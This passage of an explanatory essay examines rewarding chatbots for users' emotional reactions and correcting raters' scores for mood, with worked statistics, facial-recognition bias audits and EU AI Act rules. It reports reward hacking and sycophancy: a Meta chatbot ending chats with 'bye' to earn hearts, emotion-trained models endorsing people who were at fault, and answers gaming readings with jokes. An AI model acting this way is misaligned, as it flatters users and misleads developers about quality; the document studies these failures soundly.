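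The absence of a reaction is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling* points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples. If a rater doesn't smile, she may dislike the answer or just be reading it.

### Recent systems

People who rate a conversation usually do so only once, at the end. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses facial and vocal cues to work out which turns contributed to that rating. Its data come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, participants reported how positive or negative they had felt.

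Software first describes the listener's reaction to each turn in words. The description covers pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and the output of an emotion classifier trained on AffectNet. A language model then reads the transcript with these descriptions and divides the listener's final score among the speaker's turns. A smaller model learns to predict each turn's share of the score from the text alone. It then serves as the reward model for training a chatbot, so the finished chatbot needs no camera.

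The researchers trained versions of Llama 2, an older language model, with different rewards, then had crowd workers choose which version they would want to talk to again. The table shows how often the workers chose four of these versions, on everyday conversations from CANDOR and on emotional support conversations from another collection.

| Reward used in training | Everyday conversation | Emotional support |
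|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 17% |
| Emotion classifier's reading of the face | 9% | 18% |
| Final score, divided using the transcript | 20% | 31% |
| Final score, divided using transcript, face and voice | 21% | 40% |

Using the classifier's output directly as a reward made the chatbot less popular in everyday conversation than no extra training. Dividing up people's own reports worked better, and in everyday conversation the words alone worked nearly as well as the words with the face and voice. The face and voice seem to have helped more with emotional support, but the nine-point gap there may not be reliable because the researchers trained each version only once and used only 100 samples in that test.

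It is also unclear how often the method gives low scores to the right turns. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. From the transcript alone, the language model scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, but when it was also given the listener's reactions, it scored the question as clearly negative. The listener may have found the question awkward, or may have just been thinking. The survey doesn't show which, because it asked only about the conversation as a whole.

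Some systems that sound as if they read emotions use only text. The "emotion-driven" method in *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) uses the wording of the user's next message. A small language model classes the message as negative, neutral or positive, so a reply such as "thanks, that's perfect" counts in favour of the previous answer. This classifier was right 70% to 76% of the time on five sets of labelled text. Zhang reports that the method outperforms two standard ones by 3.3% and 7.6%. However, the same reward model filtered the training preferences and judged the results, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit that model's mistakes would have scored well.

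Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes recording people's brains while they rate a chatbot's answers, using scalp electrodes or an MRI scanner. Sensors could also record their heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscles. Training would then aim to maximise

r + αB − βD

Here r is the usual reward model's score and B is a brain signal related to how much the rater values the answer. D measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its earlier version, and α and β are weights. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, also suggests using signals of confidence to decide how much each rating should count.

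The proposal is purely theoretical so far. One attraction is that raters can't easily fake their brain activity. But during training a chatbot produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so a model would often have to predict the brain signals instead. The chatbot could then exploit that model's errors, even if the original recordings were genuine.

Companies also sell tools of this kind. Hume's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface with the slogan "Optimize for happiness". In *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*, Hume says it builds rewards for reinforcement learning from the same labelled recordings it uses for evaluation. Rewards based on listeners' labels favour a voice that sounds warm, whether or not the customer is happy.

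### Choosing the best of 16 answers

All of these methods favour outputs that score better. The simplest is to have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 16 answers and the score is an emotion reading, or a model's prediction of one. Assume readings and satisfaction are jointly normal and correlate at 0.30, the average correlation between reported and visible emotion in Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis.

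The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in satisfaction is that figure multiplied by the correlation:

0.30 × 1.77 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

This is a useful improvement, although choosing by satisfaction itself would raise satisfaction by 1.77 standard deviations. An answer chosen by its reading would still be less satisfying than average about 29% of the time. Each additional answer also helps less. With 1,000 to choose from, the highest reading would be 3.24 standard deviations above average, and satisfaction would rise by 0.97.

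On these assumptions, even a weak reading always helps, and choosing from more answers never does harm. But the calculation also assumes that very high readings relate to satisfaction in the same way as ordinary ones. That assumption fails if the chatbot can raise the reading without satisfying anyone.

Say it can add a joke that makes people laugh whether or not the answer is any use. The joke raises the reading by two standard deviations but lowers satisfaction by half of one, because it wastes people's time. If eight of the 16 answers contain such a joke, one of those eight will win almost every time. The best of eight draws averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean of its group, so the winner's expected scores are:

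- Reading: 1.42 + 2 = 3.42
- Satisfaction: 0.30 × 1.42 − 0.5 ≈ −0.07

The reading almost doubles, yet people are slightly less satisfied than they would be with a random answer without a joke. A developer who looked only at the readings would think the chatbot had improved a lot.

Polite smiles could cause the same problem. If people smile at a chatty, friendly chatbot as the speakers in Munich smiled at strangers, it could get many smiles for bad answers. Training would make this worse than a single round of selection, because the chatbot would produce more and more answers of the kind that were rewarded. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this optimisation pressure by the number of candidate answers, since choosing from more candidates selects answers with more extreme rewards.

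### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tested something similar, using clicks in place of cameras. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Users chose to send these reactions, so no software had to infer an emotion. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained versions of a chatbot on its scores, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

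| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

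The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The goodbye itself hadn't made the chat pleasant. After training, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had just greeted it, and the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues describe the repeated goodbyes as reward hacking.

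The reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely send a heart in response to a refusal. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

But it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, and hearts did increase after training. The problem was that people send hearts for reasons other than a helpful answer. A more accurate emotion classifier wouldn't solve this. Training on inferred emotions would probably work worse than training on hearts, because a classifier can misread a smile, and even a correctly read smile may not mean the answer was helpful.

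Still, the results don't show that developers should ignore people's reactions. New users who sent more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. Han and colleagues think the version with the lower weight struck a good balance. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which seems sensible. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one positive reaction. This makes reward hacking easier to spot, for example if immediate reactions improve while people stop coming back.

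### Flattery without misread faces

People also tend to like being agreed with. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. Training then amplifies this mirroring, which researchers call sycophancy. Rewarding a model for users' emotional reactions seems especially likely to encourage it, because hearing that you are wrong is unpleasant even when you need to know.

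*RLVER* (2025) trains a chatbot on the emotions of simulated users. A language model plays a person with a problem and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each of the chatbot's replies. The final score becomes the reward. The paper presents these scores as a way to avoid the reward hacking that affects learned reward models. The training doesn't use faces or voices, so errors in classifying them can't explain any flattery that results.

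About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from zero to half and trained a small language model on each mixture. They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

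Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. It rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of such users in the training mixture. Asking for honesty didn't measurably reduce the increase. Across the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seeking users, the figure rose by 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 for those who made no request.

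The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not. Zhang and colleagues measured this with d′, which equals z(hits) − z(false alarms). A hit is an endorsement of someone who was not at fault, a false alarm is an endorsement of someone who was, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. The original rates of 61% and 34% give a d′ of 0.69. If they rose to 73% and 47%, d′ would still be 0.69, although the model would tell many more people in the wrong that they were right. In the experiment, d′ stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the models endorsed people more readily whether or not they were at fault.

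When the researchers stated what each simulated user wanted during training, the model instead learned to endorse at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with most others.

The problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by another language model, which wasn't told the user's secret wish. Having half the users seek validation still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The conversation included the user's reactions, so the ratings probably reflected the same preference for validation. A developer who used only star ratings could have this problem too if raters give more stars to answers that agree with them.

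These were simulated people, and most of the tests used one small model. But Zhang and colleagues also examined six usable models that other teams had released after training them for empathy. Five were more likely than their original versions to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy didn't reveal the change in the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained.

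Being kind to people doesn't require agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that scoring rules can increase sycophancy when they count validation, deference or less correction as support or courtesy, but it doesn't claim that all rules favouring kindness do so. A developer could reward a chatbot for breaking bad news gently, but the listener's face would be a poor measure of gentleness, because people often look unhappy at bad news however gently it is delivered.

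## Should a reading of a person's emotion change the weight given to their ratings?

A developer could train a chatbot mainly on raters' star ratings and use emotion readings to decide how much to trust each rating, instead of rewarding the chatbot for making people smile. The developer has good reason to consider this, because a rating can depend on the rater's mood as well as on the answer, and a reward model trained on the ratings will learn from both. If software could tell that a rater was upset or exhausted, the developer could correct her rating, give it less weight or discard it. Inventors have proposed a similar method for online reviews, in which a high rating from someone in a low mood would count for more than the same rating from someone already cheerful.

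Weighting people's ratings by readings of their emotions would probably help very little, because current readings are so weak, and it could easily make the ratings worse. The main difficulty is that a rater's face also reacts to the answer she is rating.

### Where the feeling came from

Whether a feeling distorts a rating depends on its cause. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral affect, which comes from the thing a person is judging, from incidental affect, which comes from something else. If a condescending answer annoys the rater, her annoyance is integral and belongs in her rating. If she is still annoyed about a row with her landlord, the feeling is incidental, and the developer would like to remove its influence. People confuse the two because they often judge a thing by how they feel about it, and they can mistake a bad mood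 for a reaction to it.

Hotel reviews provide some evidence that incidental moods affect ratings outside the laboratory. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (2022) matched 12 years of bookings and reviews with weather records, including the weather at reviewers' homes. Reviews written on rainy days had scores 0.1 points lower, which is 59% of the difference in average score between four- and five-star hotels. Rain at home after a stay doesn't change the quality of the hotel. The researchers inferred the bad mood from the weather and from less positive wording in the reviews. People also wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, so some of the difference may come from who was writing.

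The laboratory evidence is less secure. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, researchers tried to put 61 students in a good or bad mood by having them describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, then tested whether this changed how satisfied the students said they were with their lives. Such experiments became the standard evidence that mood affects judgements. Nine later replications with larger samples mostly found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

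Even where mood affects ratings, a developer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. According to *How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior*, rain lowered ratings less when customers had had a good experience. If a developer raised all gloomy raters' ratings by the average effect, the correction would be too big for good answers and too small for bad ones.

### When many raters share a state

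In a large dataset, raters' random moods tend to cancel out, as do the quirks of individual viewers' faces. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a harder case, where stressful working conditions push many raters in the same direction for a long time.

In their model, the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state as well as on the answers, so the probability that she prefers answer A to answer B can change with her state. The reward model is trained on everyone's choices together, so it fits the average of these probabilities, weighted by how common each state is.

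If a good mood adds half a point to a rater's scores for both answers, the difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the probability that she prefers one answer to the other, which depends on that difference. An emotional state biases comparisons only if it changes which kind of answer people prefer, for instance if distressed raters choose comforting answers over practical ones. To correct for that, a developer would need to know how distress changes people's preferences, which can't be learned from a score for how sad someone looks.

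Suppose an emotional state affects a fraction f of raters' choices and raises the probability of choosing the more comforting of two answers by δ in those choices. The average probability then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Hiring more raters to work under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because their choices would contain it too.

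Training can then enlarge the shift. A reward model that fits a 53% preference for comforting answers scores them log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 higher. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier version. In an idealised version of this training, a reward advantage Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the comforting one 53% of the time if λ were 1, but 77% if λ were 0.1.

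Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar choices, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 unrelated people. If they work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on an even split then grows from about 3 points to about 14, which makes the three-point shift harder to notice but no bigger.

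All of these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, and don't claim that raters' states have affected any particular chatbot. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing chatbots' answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters increasingly favour unconditional validation the more disturbing material they have seen, but only companies with records of individual raters can test this. Outsiders could run the pilot study, which would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, not whether raters' states caused that style.

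They suggest looking for the problem in ratings data using timestamps, session lengths and the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, none of which requires a camera. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the chatbot version and changes in the instructions.

### Correcting a rating

To estimate the possible gain from correcting star ratings, suppose that half the variance in ratings comes from the quality of the answers, 20% from the raters' states and 30% from noise, and that the three are unrelated. A rating's correlation with quality is then √0.5 ≈ 0.707.

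Now the developer adds an emotion reading that correlates with rater state at 0.30, the figure used earlier for readings and satisfaction. The developer fits a straight line that predicts ratings from readings and keeps only the part of each rating that the line doesn't predict. With the total variance set to 1, the covariance between readings and ratings is 0.30 × √0.2 ≈ 0.134. The correction removes the square of this, 0.018, from the variance of the ratings. The new correlation with quality is

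0.5 / (√0.5 × √0.982) ≈ 0.714

This improvement is less than one hundredth, and it depends on the emotion reading being unrelated to the answer's quality, but good answers please people. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* found that people's feelings and satisfaction ratings rise and fall together, but did not establish which causes which. If a good answer makes a rater both smile and give more stars, the correction will treat part of the answer's quality as the rater's mood.

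Suppose the reading also correlates with quality at 0.30. Its covariance with the ratings rises to 0.134 + 0.30 × √0.5 ≈ 0.346. The correction now removes more variance from the ratings (0.120), but it also lowers their covariance with quality from 0.5 to 0.427:

0.427 / (√0.5 × √0.880) ≈ 0.643

The corrected ratings are clearly worse than the originals. In this example, the correction makes ratings worse once the reading's correlation with quality exceeds about 0.06, and a tendency to smile even faintly at good answers might produce a correlation that large.

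A careful developer could avoid most of this by reading the rater's face before the answer appears. Her expression can't be a reaction to an answer she hasn't seen, although it may still be a reaction to the previous one. If the answers come in random order, that will matter little. But this only gets the developer back to 0.714, and other methods do better on the same assumptions:

| Method | Correlation with quality |
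|---|---|
| One rating, uncorrected | 0.707 |
| Corrected with a reading related only to state | 0.714 |
| Corrected with a reading related to state and quality | 0.643 |
| Corrected with a perfect measure of state | 0.791 |
| Compared with the rater's average for the session | 0.771 |
| Average of two raters in the same state | 0.767 |
| Average of two raters in unrelated states | 0.816 |

The session average works because a mood that lasts all session raises or lowers all of a rater's scores. The figure is for a rater who scores 20 answers in random order while her mood stays the same. It would be lower if her mood changed from one answer to the next. The figures for two raters apply when both have the same idea of quality, which is more plausible for computer code than for poems. Under these conditions, a second rater whose mood is unrelated to the first's helps more than a perfect mood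 detector, because averaging their scores also reduces noise from other sources.

### Discarding ratings

Other developers might prefer to discard suspicious ratings. Suppose raters' emotional states have distorted 100 of 1,000 ratings, and a detector flags 35% of the distorted ratings and 10% of the sound ones. Discarding the flagged ratings would remove 35 distorted ratings and 90 sound ones, so 72% of the 125 discarded ratings would be sound. Of the remaining 875 ratings, 65 would be distorted, lowering the distorted share from 10% to 7.4%. Giving the flagged ratings half weight instead would lower it only to 8.8%.

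If the distorted ratings are random noise, the developer would have done better to keep every rating. The ability to detect a difference between two answers is proportional to a√n, where n is the number of ratings and a is the fraction that are sound. Here a√n falls from 28.5 to 27.4, because the loss of 90 sound ratings outweighs the benefit of removing 35 distorted ones.

The filter makes more sense against a shared shift, which a larger dataset wouldn't remove. In the earlier example, distress affected 20% of the choices and turned an even split into 53% to 47%. The same detector would lower the affected share to 15.3% and the shift from 3 points to 2.3. Most of the bias would remain, and a developer who believed the filter had removed it might stop looking.

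False alarms are also unlikely to be random. People frown at bad answers, so a detector that flags unhappy faces will discard more of the ratings given to bad answers. Suppose half of the 900 sound ratings are of good answers, which get four stars, and half are of bad answers, which get two. If the detector wrongly flags 4% of the first group and 16% of the second, it still discards 90 sound ratings, but 72 of them are of bad answers. The average of the sound ratings rises from 3.00 to 3.07 stars although the chatbot hasn't changed. The detector may also wrongly flag some groups of raters more often than others.

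### The smile and the two stars

Consider the woman who smiled at the chatbot's answer and gave it two stars. Someone who thinks that good moods inflate ratings would lower her rating. Someone who thinks that a smile reveals what she really thought would raise it. Both would be using the same reading, and either could be right:

| What happened | What to do with the two stars |
|---|---|
| She laughed at a silly mistake in the answer | Keep them |
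| Good news before work had made her generous | Lower the rating |
| She thought that one star was the best score | Change it to four |
| She was glad her shift was ending and clicked without reading | Discard it |
| She enjoyed the style, but her instructions were to rate accuracy | Keep them |
| The classifier misread her face, or she smiled from habit | Keep them |

A better classifier would help only with the last row. The others differ in why she smiled or how she used the scale, which her face doesn't show. Even if she said she felt amused, we couldn't tell which row applies, because amusement fits several.

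### What raters are there to do

The calculations so far assume that each answer has a quality that raters try to measure, but some ratings have a different purpose. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters.

Raters can have three roles. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked mostly like this, and its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the second, raters provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, they have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, much like a small legislature. Coyne thinks a single rater has no such authority. A group may have it if its members are a random or representative sample of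 the public, but probably only if the designers have also agreed to be bound by its choices.

Coyne's paper isn't about emotion readings, but the three roles have different implications for them:

| Role | Coyne's example | Correcting for mood |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Permissible, but designers can check ratings against their own judgement |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | Suitable if it makes the ratings more accurate |
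| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Suitable only if the mood is untypical of the community |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a position on a disputed election? | Overrides the people who were meant to decide |

Correcting ratings for the rater's mood makes the most sense when the ratings are evidence about facts. If a tired pharmacist misjudges a dose, she has made a mistake and would probably want someone to fix it.

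Correcting ratings for emotion is harder to justify when they are used as evidence of people's preferences, because the people who use chatbots are also sometimes tired, lonely or upset. If distressed raters prefer comforting answers, distressed users may prefer them too, and ratings from calm people would be a poor guide to what those users want. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences, in what state, should define alignment. A developer could reasonably decide to use people's calmer preferences, but that is a decision about what the chatbot should be like, which an emotion classifier's output can't settle.

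Where raters have authority, anger is no more a reason to discount their ratings than it is to discount a citizen's vote. Anger is also often the appropriate response, as when an answer insults the rater's group. Coyne notes that outsiders often fail to anticipate how a decision will harm the people it affects. Filtering out ratings made with negative emotion could remove the reports of the raters who had noticed the harm.

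This objection applies to fewer projects than it may seem, because most paid raters are not a representative sample and nobody has given them authority. But companies sometimes describe their chatbots as reflecting what people want. Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for a mismatch between a company's public description of the process and how it treats the ratings. A company that advertised public input while quietly reweighting it by facial expression would be guilty of misattribution, and it could seem to share responsibility with raters whose choices it had overruled.

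### Checks that don't read emotions

The easiest way to find out why the rater smiled and gave two stars is to ask her. Asking "What was wrong with this answer?" would distinguish between most of the explanations in the table. Developers could also ask raters at the start of a shift how they are feeling and whether anything is bothering them.

Asking raters how they feel may itself reduce the effect of mood on their ratings. In experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues review, mood stopped affecting people's judgements once they realised that it came from something irrelevant, such as the weather. But some people overcorrected, and people with chronic anxiety went on relying on their mood even when they knew its source. A developer should therefore ask a random half of the raters and compare their ratings with those of the other half. Raters also need to know that they won't lose pay for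 admitting that they are tired, or they will say that they feel fine.

Developers can also show people the same item twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If people always chose a side, and each choice independently matched a stable preference with the same probability, that probability would be 80% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). When they had called one answer much better, they repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. Asking how strong a preference is takes one extra click and seems to identify some unreliable ratings without any information about the rater's mood.

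People's judgements are much steadier on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters, and 46 of 48 ratings of these pairs were the maximum similarity score.

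Repeated items can also determine how much each person's ratings count. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had participants choose suitable actions for a robot in 1,800 scenarios and repeated 20 of them. It gave more weight to participants who answered the repeated scenarios more consistently. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes than removing workers for disagreeing with others, as the MSP-Podcast team did, because someone can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent.

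Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's chatbot ratings, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and changed their score by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person probably had no real opinion to report. They classified another 14 as preferences formed on the spot, which can change with whatever the rater happens to notice. The three scores for "Hello" show that something is wrong with the ratings, whether or not the rater's mood changed.

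Consistency checks can change the results a lot. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and high scores may come partly from the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect people who steadily interpret a word differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass, and so would one who had been under the same strain all month.

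Developers can try to prevent fatigue instead of detecting it. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) limited each annotator to 30 tasks of ten recordings per project, and included repeated recordings to check consistency. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on Icelandic blog comments, people completed fewer of the tasks that came later in the list. The researchers suspected fatigue or a preference for the earlier tasks, and suggested randomising the order. That would keep the same items from always being rated by tired people, though it wouldn't reduce the fatigue itself.

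*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that used people's mood and fatigue to choose who should label each item, which avoids overruling them afterwards. The system reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue made them less accurate. The tasks also had known answers, such as recognising handwritten digits. The result shows what a developer could gain by knowing people's states, but it doesn't show that anyone can read those states from a face.

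A company with its own raters could measure the effect of fatigue directly. It would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs of answers at the start of a work shift, near the end, or just after a break. If tired raters chose comforting answers more often, that would be the kind of shared shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. With about 175 independent choices from fresh raters and 175 from tired ones, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the 15 points in their example. Results from the third group would show whether a break removes it.

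## Who bears the errors, and what does the law allow?

If a company discarded ratings because of emotion readings, some raters would lose more of their work than others. Audits suggest that a negative reading is less trustworthy when the face isn't white, and one recent classifier mislabelled more than half the faces of people aged 70 and over. In the European Union, a company that inferred its paid raters' emotions from their faces or voices would probably break the law anyway.

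### Negative readings of smiling faces

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue tested two commercial services on the official photographs of professional basketball players, 400 of them according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. On average, Face++ scored Black players' faces as twice as angry as white players' faces, and Microsoft's Face API scored them as three times as contemptuous, Rhue reported in The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

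Black players might have smiled less in their photographs, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still scored the Black players as angrier than the white players. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. Nobody asked the players what they felt, but there is no obvious reason why Black players would have been angrier than white players with the same smile, so the difference probably came from the software.

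In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace, which contains 108,000 photographs of people whose race was labelled by observers. They then sampled 2,650 of the results, balancing race and predicted emotion as far as they could, and checked which faces were smiling or neutral. The table covers only faces the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

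| Observed race | Actually smiling | Actually neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

With the two columns combined, 84% of the negative readings of Black faces were of people who were smiling or had no visible expression, compared with 56% for white faces. Every difference from white faces was statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino faces.

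These percentages aren't false-alarm rates, which would show what share of smiling or neutral faces got negative readings. Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce the same percentages for every group, but that holds only if the groups frown about equally often in the photographs. If Black people in FairFace rarely frowned, even a fair model's few negative readings of them would mostly be mistakes. Whatever the cause, negative readings in this collection were less likely to be correct when the person was Black.

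One possible cause is the training data. Khan and Stinson found that only 4% of the images they sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin tones. They also cite research in which people were more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. If annotators have the same prejudice, a model can learn it from their labels, and a test that uses those labels would count the prejudiced answers as correct. Khan and Stinson couldn't check for this because their sample included too few dark-skinned people.

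### Age, disability and culture

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports the accuracy of a face classifier built for an art installation. It was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of African Americans. The gap between women (69.8%) and men (66.2%) was smaller. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.6% for those aged 70 and over. The developers left this gap because they couldn't find more training photographs of older people, who weren't the installation's main audience. That decision is reasonable for an artwork but would be a bad one for a system like NEC's, which is meant for everyone in an evacuation shelter.

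None of these audits measured errors for disabled or neurodivergent people. *See the Emotion* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition from brain recordings, names neurodiversity among the factors that can affect such systems. But its participants were mostly aged 18 to 35, and its datasets don't record race or culture. An autistic rater, or one with partial facial paralysis, might get wrong readings all day without changing the overall accuracy figure. To find such errors, a developer would have to test the software with disabled people and ask them what they felt.

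Culture can matter more than race or age did in these audits. For example, the model trained on Americans' reactions to videos failed on Japanese viewers.

### When one group gets more false alarms

Suppose two groups of raters each give 1,000 ratings. Emotional states distort 10% of the ratings in both groups, and a detector catches 35% of the distorted ones, as in the earlier filter example. But the detector also flags 20% of the first group's undistorted ratings and only 10% of the second group's.

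| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted ratings discarded | 35 | 35 |
| Sound ratings discarded | 180 | 90 |
| All ratings discarded | 215 | 125 |
| Distorted share of the ratings kept | 8.3% | 7.4% |

The first group loses more ratings, and those it keeps are also slightly worse on average, although both groups did equally good work.

The effect on the chatbot might be small. The first group's share of the data falls from 50% to 47.3%. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer answer A, support for A falls only from 50% to 49.5%.

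The raters could suffer much more. Suppose the company stops hiring anyone with more than 17% of their ratings flagged. If each rater gives 1,000 ratings and is flagged at the average rate for their group, the company will drop almost everyone in the first group and almost no one in the second. The chatbot will then learn from the second group alone, and support for A will fall to 40%.

### Looking cheerful for the software

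The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe several workplace uses of emotion recognition. Call centres can use webcams and voice analysis to track whether employees look or sound angry. Other systems monitor the emotional tone of video meetings, assess job applicants or check whether supermarket staff look happy. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) confirms that some employers monitor emotions, but these examples don't show how many.

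Employees who know about the software have a reason to put on expressions for it, and some may have to exaggerate more than others. Rhue told the Smith Brain Trust (2022) that, according to research on emotional labour (displaying the feelings a job demands), African Americans often have to show more exaggerated positive emotion to seem as positive as other people. Microsoft's service would have given Black employees the same reason to exaggerate, since Black players needed broad smiles to avoid the extra contempt scores.

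This performance also makes the readings less useful. In the earlier example, the rater enjoyed 20 of every 100 answers, and a smile meant enjoyment 38% of the time. Suppose she learns that her employer is counting smiles, and she starts to smile at 90% of the answers she enjoys and 80% of the others. Of every 100 answers, she now smiles at 82 and enjoys 18 of those, so a smile means enjoyment only 22% of the time. That is barely above the 20% of all answers she enjoys, so her smiles give the employer almost no information about which ones she enjoyed.

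### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts faces, voices, heartbeats, brain signals, eye movements and typing rhythm among these characteristics. The data count as biometric even if they can't be used to identify the person.

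The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes merely detecting an obvious expression, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* sets out. A broadcaster can therefore use software to count how often its presenters smile, but software that infers a presenter is happy counts as emotion recognition. FACS also separates an expression from the emotion inferred from it.

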